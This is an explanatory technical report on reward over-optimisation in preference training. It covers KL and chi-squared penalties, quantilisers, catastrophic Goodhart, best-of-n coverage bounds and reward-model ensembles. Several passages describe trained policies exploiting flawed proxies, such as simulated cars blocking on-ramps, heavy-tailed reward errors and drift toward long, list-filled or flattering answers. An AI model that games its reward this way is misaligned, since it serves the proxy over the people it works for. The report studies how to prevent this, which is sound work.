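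DPO can also vary β between comparisons. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the effect of a slightly different β from the outputs of the current policy and the reference, both of which DPO already computes. This is possible because the optimal policy for a weight of β/λ is proportional to π_ref^(1−λ) × π_β^λ, where π_β is the optimal policy for β.

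### Why the penalty tolerates lost variety

The penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so it stays small when the policy loses variety. A policy that drops nine tenths of what the reference would produce receives a penalty of 2.3 nats, or 0.12 points of reward when β is 0.05.

π* still gives some probability to every output that the reference can produce, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse. But that probability can be tiny. In the three-answer example with β at 0.02, B falls from nearly half of all answers to about one in 57,000.

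*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that the optimum itself often lacks variety, so a better training algorithm would not help. One reason is that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At a β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 22,000. The other reason applies when rewards are equal, as with two correct answers to a mathematics problem. The ratio of their probabilities then stays the same as under the reference, so a correct method that the reference used 50 times less often than another remains 50 times rarer, however small β is.

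Evidence is mixed on whether penalising KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref) solves this. KL(π_ref ‖ π) becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any output the reference model can produce. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that the usual direction led to a single style of solution and the opposite direction to several. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics from the usual direction, and suggests that the opposite direction kept the outputs more random than was useful.

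GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the penalty changes the optimal policy but does not guarantee varied outputs. With the reversed penalty, the optimum is β × π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with β at 0.02, A has a probability of 9.8%, B 3.5% and C 87%. B keeps some probability, but C is as dominant as before, and the mean true value is 0.46.

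GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good outputs that are rare under the reference. Two outputs have equal probability under π* when the rarer one has a reward higher by β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. For two good answers with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.004 and β at 0.1, MARA would add 0.46 to the reward of the second. In their tests on language models and a molecule generator, MARA increased variety with no loss of quality. But the bonus cancels the reference's restraint on rare outputs, the same restraint that held back C. MARA is therefore safest when a reliable check, rather than a fallible reward model, determines which outputs are good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes the reward, dividing it by the probability of the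 outcome so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

A model that cannot represent π* exactly may lose still more variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where each answer is either right or wrong. The ideal target is then the reference distribution restricted to right answers. A policy's divergence from this target is infinite if the policy ever gives a wrong answer, as practically every language model does, so training has to aim at a softer target. The paper shows that a model unable to match the softer target tends to concentrate on the outputs most likely to be valid instead of covering all the right ones.

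A model can also become less random by improving, as when it stops giving 50 different wrong answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) separates this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, and proposes a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's distributions over correct answers alone. On mathematics problems, this penalty outperformed an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. The ordinary penalty discourages all changes from the reference, including improvements. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it preserves variety but somewhat lowers training accuracy, a trade-off that is worthwhile mainly when the starting model is already capable.

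### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to stay near a reference distribution, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A q-quantiliser ranks the reference's outputs by proxy score and samples at random from the top fraction q. In the three-answer example with q at 0.1, the top tenth of the probability is all of C (0.02) and part of A (0.08), so the quantiliser gives C 20% of the time and A 80%, for a mean true value of 0.80. With q at 0.5 the mean is 0.88, better than any KL-penalised optimum in the example. But with q at 0.02 or less, the quantiliser always answers C.

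Its attraction is a bound on expected harm. Sampling from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each output by at most 1/q. Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ P(y) × c(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y)/q) × c(y) = (1/q) × expected harm under the reference.

A 0.1-quantiliser therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as the reference. No other method with the same guarantee can achieve a higher proxy score. If a method gave some output more than 1/q times its reference probability, it would break the guarantee in the case where only that output is harmful. The best a method can do is give the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the guarantee allows, which is what a quantiliser does.

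A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than a quantiliser does. The 0.1-quantiliser's divergence from the reference is at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 20%, multiplying the expected harm by 200,000. Best-of-n has a guarantee like the quantiliser's, because it makes any particular response at most n times as likely as under the reference. But Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples, and a 60,000-fold limit gives little protection.

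The bound may also be too loose if ordinary outputs from the reference already carry a substantial risk, because it allows ten times that risk. Repeated choices weaken the bound further. A model that sampled from the top half of its options at each of 20 tokens could make a particular sequence about a million times more likely, so the quantiliser should rank whole responses rather than individual tokens.

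Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined when the bound protects actual performance. If the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates the reference's actions by at most k on average, the quantiliser's average true score is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. This guarantee disappears if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, because very good actions may offset very bad ones in the reference's average, and the quantiliser may keep only the bad ones.

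Carey tested quantilisers that learned from human play in altered versions of three simulated tasks. In all three, the quantilisers got better true scores than reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy. But only the strictest quantiliser in the hopping robot task did substantially better than imitating all the human play, and in the other two tasks quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the guarantee applied, because it was the only one where the proxy could not underrate performance.

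## When the penalty fails, and when it is left out

A KL penalty can fail when very large errors in the proxy are common enough, because a policy can then earn an enormous proxy reward while staying close to the reference distribution. Some researchers have responded with stricter penalties. Many developers who train on answers that a program can check now omit the penalty.

### Rare but enormous errors

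In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the proxy's error. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that exp(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

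Suppose that under the reference the error exceeds t with probability t⁻², for every t above 1. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that moves 0.1% of its probability onto responses with such errors, and otherwise copies the reference, has a KL divergence of

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log 0.999 = 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The policy's expected reward rises by at least 1,000, because one response in a thousand gets a reward above a million. If the policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities for those responses, their errors average two million and the gain is about 2,000. The true value doesn't improve if these responses are no better than the others.

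The same gain of 2,000 costs even less if the policy favours larger errors less often.

| Errors favoured | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 1.5 |
| Above 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Above 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.001% | 0.0002 |

Moving a small probability p onto errors above t, which have probability q under the reference, adds roughly p × log(p/q) nats of KL divergence and raises the expected reward by at least p × t. The divergence per unit of reward is therefore at most about log(1/q)/t. If q = t⁻², this bound is 2 log(t)/t, which shrinks to zero as t grows, but with an exponential tail, q = exp(−t), it stays at one nat per unit.

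Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and any M and ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the first below ε. The result carries over to language models because each token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. For a light-tailed distribution, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. So if the true value is light-tailed and the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward whose true value is practically no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and it can occur even when the error and the true value are not independent.

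Such a policy would be hard to recognise from a sample of its outputs, since 999 responses in 1,000 would look like the reference policy's. It should be easier to notice during training, because a reward of a million would stand out.

The theorems show that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, and the true value might then grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. A policy in such training might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Once the errors supply most of the reward, lowering the quality barely reduces the reward and leaves more of the KL budget for larger errors.

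Replacing the penalty with a filter doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold, and the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept responses falls back to the reference's average, since almost every response that passes does so because of its error.

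### Light-tailed errors and the question of independence

If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, weakening the penalty keeps improving the true value, with no peak. In the earlier example of normal noise with a quarter of the true value's variance, the optimal policy gains 2 units of true value at β = 0.5 and 4 units at β = 0.25, with divergences of 2.5 and 10 nats respectively.

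Kwa and colleagues state a general theorem that the true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that the true value has no upper bound. Their formal statement leaves out the independence assumption, but they say in their discussion that the theorem needs it. The tails must also shrink faster than exponentially, because with an exponential tail and a small enough β, the penalised reward is unbounded and no optimal policy exists.

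To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores were approximately normally distributed on the Llama texts and harder to classify on the random tokens, but the Llama texts are closer to what a policy would start from.

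Samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.4 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a tiny divergence yields a huge reward. The search covered only a small fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests, but does not prove, that the error is also light-tailed.

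If reward models have light-tailed errors, and light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value do no lasting damage, the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on the true value. Training a policy toward responses with large errors may also favour features that people dislike, such as repetition or flattery.

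Requiring the proxy to be right on average at every level of true value isn't enough. In their counterexample, the true value is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exact for responses with a true value outside the range −1 to 1, and within that range it adds normal noise with variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from lucky responses in the middle range, because a noise term of 6 is far more common than a true value of 6. Selecting ever harder for the score therefore cannot push the average true value above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the lucky responses those with a true value near 1 need the least luck, so the average approaches 1.)

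A developer can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward, as researchers did when they limited score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. But clipping distorts the reward if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards may receive the same penalty for a huge loss as for a moderate one.

### The chi-squared penalty

The KL divergence counts the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become, so a billionfold increase counts as only 21 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

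χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π, minus 1.

The policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about one million, because a thousandth of its responses are a billion times more likely than under the reference model. The chi-squared divergence is the same in all the other rows of the table.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is the right quantity to penalise because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let the coverage coefficient C be the average ratio, or 1 + χ². A low C means that the reference often produces the kinds of response that the policy gives. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

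average error under π ≤ √C × root-mean-square error under π_ref.

If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference's responses, its average error on the responses of a policy with C = 4 is therefore at most 0.2. The bound is infinite if the mean squared error is infinite, as it is for the t⁻² tail, so even a chi-squared penalty does not fully protect against errors with a tail that heavy.

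The penalty also changes the shape of the optimal policy. Maximising average reward − (β/2) × χ² gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier three-answer example, where the proxy overrated the rare bad answer C, the best mean true value under a KL penalty was 0.82. Under a chi-squared penalty it is 0.87. At β = 0.02, C takes 14% of the probability instead of 86%. But if β falls to 0.002, the policy always answers C, so the designer still has to choose β sensibly.

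Huang and colleagues turned this into a small change to DPO, called χPO. DPO's implied reward is β × log(π/π_ref). χPO adds the probability ratio itself, making the reward β × (π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)), and limits how large the reward differences can become. It keeps the logarithm because, under a pure chi-squared penalty, the policy can give a response zero probability, and the algebra behind DPO then fails.

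They prove that, with a well-chosen β, the learned policy falls short of any given competitor by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly the data cover the competitor. The policy therefore does about as well as any alternative that the data cover well. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the model can represent the ideal policy. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

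They illustrate the difference between DPO and χPO with four responses. The reference gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth response is worth 0. With ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears, and the learner then has to guess which is the good one. If it guesses wrong, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response 94% of the time, for a mean true value of 0.03, far below the reference's 0.30. χPO gives that response 26% of the time and achieves 0.36. A larger β would raise DPO's result to 0.34. But as n grows, DPO approaches the decent response's value exponentially more slowly than χPO does, even with the best β for each.

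They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods are indistinguishable in the usual setting of one pass with β at 0.05. χPO does better when the developer trains too long or chooses too small a β. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because at any given β χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Training too long can still hurt χPO, whose win rate fell after four passes at the higher β.

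### Coverage and best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same analysis to selection among sampled responses. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses, and let C be the coverage of some good policy that one would like to match. They prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of that policy by at least ¼ × ε√C, however many samples it draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

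C × log(1/ε) / n + ε√n.

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises, because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is under the reference, so its coverage coefficient can be as large as n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.31 at about 440 samples. By 10,000 samples the sum exceeds 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

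Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can guarantee only a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. Ignoring constant factors, at ε = 0.001 the shortfall is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n does much better if the good policy never makes any single response much more likely than the reference does.

The problem is that n controls both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate λ in the chi-squared formula. It then accepts each sample from the reference with a probability proportional to max(0, (r − λ)/β), and returns the first one accepted. With the right β, the algorithm matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and drawing more samples never takes performance below a fixed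 floor. The number of samples it needs is roughly proportional to 1/β, whereas imitating a KL-penalised policy in the same way can require a number exponential in 1/β.

They tested it on mathematics and science questions with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 samples (best-of-n) lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the new algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% against 12.4%. The new algorithm was ahead in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison used the best β for the new algorithm but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n, so it shows the benefit over careless sampling but is weaker evidence of a benefit over best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

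Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong questions also favour best-of-n. Best-of-n does well when no single response needs an unusually large increase in probability. That condition holds for a policy that gives only the correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, because it makes each of them more likely by the same factor.

### Correlated proxies and the states an agent visits

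Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the premise that a designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a score that tracks the goal under that behaviour. They therefore define a proxy as a score whose correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions of a base policy. The correlation requirement excludes scores that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition of reward hacking is stricter than this report's definition of over-optimisation, because a policy can pass its peak true reward and still be better than where it started.

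In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and under normal driving the two are correlated. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. This broke the correlation, which had held because people hardly ever stop on a ramp for good.

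The proposed penalty compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, instead of comparing their choices in each state. Small differences in choices can add up over many decisions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, and the base policy has a 0.001% chance at each one of entering a state it cannot leave. Raising that chance to 0.1% adds only 0.004 nats of KL divergence per decision, but the overall chance of entering that state rises from 1% to 63%. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy which tended to give slightly less insulin at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

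Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² compares how often the policy and the base policy produce each state–action pair, and the bound requires that the policy never enter a situation that the base policy never enters. If r is 0.6, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.33. If χ² is 2 instead, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee an improvement. The designer needs to know r or have a reliable estimate of it. The paper also shows that penalties on action choices alone cannot, in general, provide such a bound.

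Agents cannot compute these frequencies directly, so the team trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato watering |
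|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on state–action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

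Every penalty prevented the collapse that came from optimising the proxy alone. The glucose results are the strongest evidence for penalising state visits, because penalties on actions did no better than the base policy there. The two kinds of penalty differ for agents that use tools over many steps, but they are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response. There, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between runs. Kwa and colleagues point out that a penalty on state visits is still vulnerable to heavy tails if it uses KL divergence.

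Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the theorem's bound is weak. They calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a correlation of r, and train the policy to do well against it. Their version of the bound is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For the policy above, with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, this guarantees 0.6 instead of 0.33. The two bounds reach zero at the same point, so they certify the same policies as improvements and differ only in how much improvement they guarantee. The new training objective achieved a higher worst-case reward than the older one in all five environments. When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method also shows which weights would do the most damage, so a designer can see where the proxy is vulnerable.

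### Training on checkable answers

Many developers stopped using a penalty while theorists were proposing stronger ones. Lambert describes this change in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program, rather than a learned reward model, checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help the model learn, and developers of tool-using agents have since done the same. GLM-5's developers removed it from the Chinese open-weight model's training "to accelerate RL improvement", and the training recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

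The main justification for removing the penalty is that a checker is much harder to exploit than a reward model. A reward of 0 or 1 is also bounded, so the heavy-tail argument does not apply. But a checker can still be a poor proxy, as were the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used to reward programs. Removing the penalty is safest when the checker covers everything that matters.

Without a penalty, the policy does not necessarily keep moving away from the starting model. Lambert shows a run on OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. One explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, which biases it towards solutions close to where it began. In experiments that Lambert cites, the divergence on a new task explained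 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot of its old tasks.

The clearest measurement of the trade-off comes from TMax, a recipe Lambert helped develop for training agents that work in a command-line terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero. Instability grew when the agent took more than ten turns and did not occur when it took fewer than five.

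In these long tasks, developers are more concerned about a different kind of drift, between the copy of the model that writes the responses and the copy in training. The first may be several updates behind the second, and the software that runs it may calculate slightly different probabilities. Training can then become unstable even if the policy is still close to its starting point. Newer methods therefore restrict the gap between the two copies. DPPO, for example, estimates how far their distributions differ at each token and leaves the token out of the update if the difference is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use similar rules. These rules stabilise training, but they do not limit how far the policy can move over thousands of updates, so they do not replace the old penalty as a guard against a bad proxy.

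Developers can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. This limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far. Each complete round of training multiplies probabilities by exp(r/β), so m rounds multiply them by exp(mr/β), as a single round with a weight of β/m would. In the three-answer example, five rounds at β = 0.1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.02, which answers C 86% of the time. Resetting lets a model trained with a trustworthy checker keep improving after the original penalty would have stopped it, but it also gradually removes the penalty's protection against a flawed reward model.

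### Limiting the damage without repairing the proxy

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that a KL penalty only restricts the optimisation of a proxy that is still wrong, and that it also holds back real improvements. Gao and colleagues found that a heavier penalty worked much like stopping early, which supports this criticism.

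Their alternative assumes that the true rewards for a prompt's possible responses differ from the proxy's by at most δ in total. They choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for the true rewards. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0.9. If δ is 0.05, the policy always gives the first, but if δ is 0.5, it gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. In training, the method adds a bonus for responses that score well but have too little probability.

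In their benchmark, this method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO (a relative of PPO) and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79, so pessimism about a proxy can reduce performance more than the proxy's errors do. But as δ grows, the new method's solution approaches a uniform choice among all possible responses, most of which are gibberish, whereas a heavy KL penalty returns the policy to a working language model.

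The penalty's advantages are that it takes little computation and does not require anyone to know where the proxy is wrong. It needs only the reference model's probabilities for text that the policy has already written. Methods based on correlation or worst-case rewards need an estimate of r or δ, and collecting better comparisons costs money. The bound on gains also limits losses. If true values are normally distributed under the reference, the average true value of a policy K nats away cannot fall more than √(2K) standard deviations below the reference's, whatever the proxy rewards. At half a nat, that limit is one standard deviation.

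That protection is weak at the distances developers use. The summarisation policies that people liked were 14 to 18 nats from their reference, where the bound allows a loss of more than five standard deviations. The protection fails entirely if the harm itself is heavy-tailed, as with rare disasters. The good results at those distances must therefore have depended heavily on reward models that were mostly right about the responses the policies produced. Kwa and colleagues likewise conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

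## Making the reward model harder to exploit

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but leaves the reward model's errors in place. Other remedies change the score by combining several reward models, lowering scores that are uncertain, limiting the benefit of high scores, or collecting new judgements during training. Most of them work better on errors that differ between reward models than on errors that all reward models share.

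### Ensembles

If several reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree about a response, some of them must be wrong about it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues used this disagreement to make the score more cautious. Their ensembles had five members with the same pretrained base and the same data. The members differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. The team compared three ways of combining the scores:

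mean = average of the five scores

worst case = lowest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted = average − λ × variance of the five scores.

Suppose the five models give response A scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and response B scores of 0.5, 1.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.5.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Variance | 0.004 | 2.3 |
| Worst case | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.35 |

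B has the higher mean, but A is ahead on both cautious scores. Any λ above about 0.22 puts A first. B may still be the better response, in which case caution leads to a worse choice.

Coste and colleagues optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and measured the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With up to 12,500 samples, the plain mean led to over-optimisation because one inflated score can raise it, but neither cautious score did. With PPO, the cautious scores eliminated over-optimisation only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

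Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. For a given task and size, the resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time.

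The Bradley–Terry formula lets each model add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. A model that happened to score everything ten points higher than the others would never supply the minimum. To correct for this, the team added a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n with a single reward model of the largest size had a win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members came from five separate runs. In reinforcement learning, too, the evaluator's score fell least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

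Some faults remained even there. The share of chatbot answers that contained a list rose from roughly 8% in the human preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. For example, if quality rises with length among short answers, five straight lines fitted to those answers would all predict that very long answers are excellent.

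A formula shows how much shared error matters. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of k models has variance

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ at 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, its policy converges to the best one for the true reward, but if the models share a bias, the policy converges to the best one for the biased average.

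An ensemble of reward models from different families can still give a poor training signal. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the lower of two scores from such models. Its responses grew to 728 tokens, and independent judge models preferred them to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained with one reward model. The ensemble result comes from only two training runs.

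### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every response five times. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the models' parameters, so that only one model has to run during policy training. This works because all the models start from the same pretrained network and their parameters remain close enough that networks with parameters in between are good reward models too. Averaging fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

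The paper uses a simplified two-layer model to explain how averaging the parameters of reward models differs from averaging their scores. If a training run learns a given feature with probability p, averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to p², because both layers have to contain the feature. Averaging parameters therefore lowers the weight of a feature that 90% of runs learn from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of a feature that 20% learn from 0.2 to 0.04. Features that only a few runs learn often come from memorising wrong labels. When the team reversed a quarter of the training labels, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the errors than an ensemble did and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

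By the same formula, a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight, so WARM cannot remove a preference for long answers that all the runs share. WARM also depends on shared pretraining, which made Eisenstein and colleagues' less compute-intensive ensembles less varied.

On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single reward model. The judge was the same language model that had supplied the training labels. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak, possibly because the four extra models were each less accurate. To limit computation, Ramé and colleagues compared WARM only with ensembles of two, so they did not show that it beats a larger ensemble.

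### Pessimism with a single reward model

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces AdvPO, which avoids having to train and run an ensemble by estimating uncertainty from the features in one reward model's last layer. A response counts as uncertain if its features are unlike those that determined the training comparisons. AdvPO needs the reward model's training data, which a developer using someone else's reward model may not have. Notin and colleagues apply the same idea when they use decoder uncertainty in molecular design.

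*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to be cautious. The model must still predict the human comparisons well, but training also lowers its scores for responses that win a best-of-n selection under the current reward model, because these are the ones it is most likely to overrate. Selecting them by sampling avoids training a policy and a reward model against each other, which is unstable.

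In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues proposed a correction to the policy's updates that leaves the reward model unchanged. They use a training method related to GRPO, in which the policy generates several responses to a prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, so an error in the sign can reinforce a bad response.

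Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign. The score is w·h plus a constant, where h lists the response's features and w their weights. The advantage is therefore w·(h − average h), and a change of length ε in w alters it by at most ε times the length of (h − average h). The sign is safe for changes smaller than

radius = |advantage| / length of (h − average h).

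The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie 1 and 10 units from the group's average, so their radii are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε at 0.04, the multipliers are 0.92 and 0.2, and the more distant response has much less influence on training. A response whose radius is smaller than ε gets a negative multiplier, which reverses the effect of its advantage.

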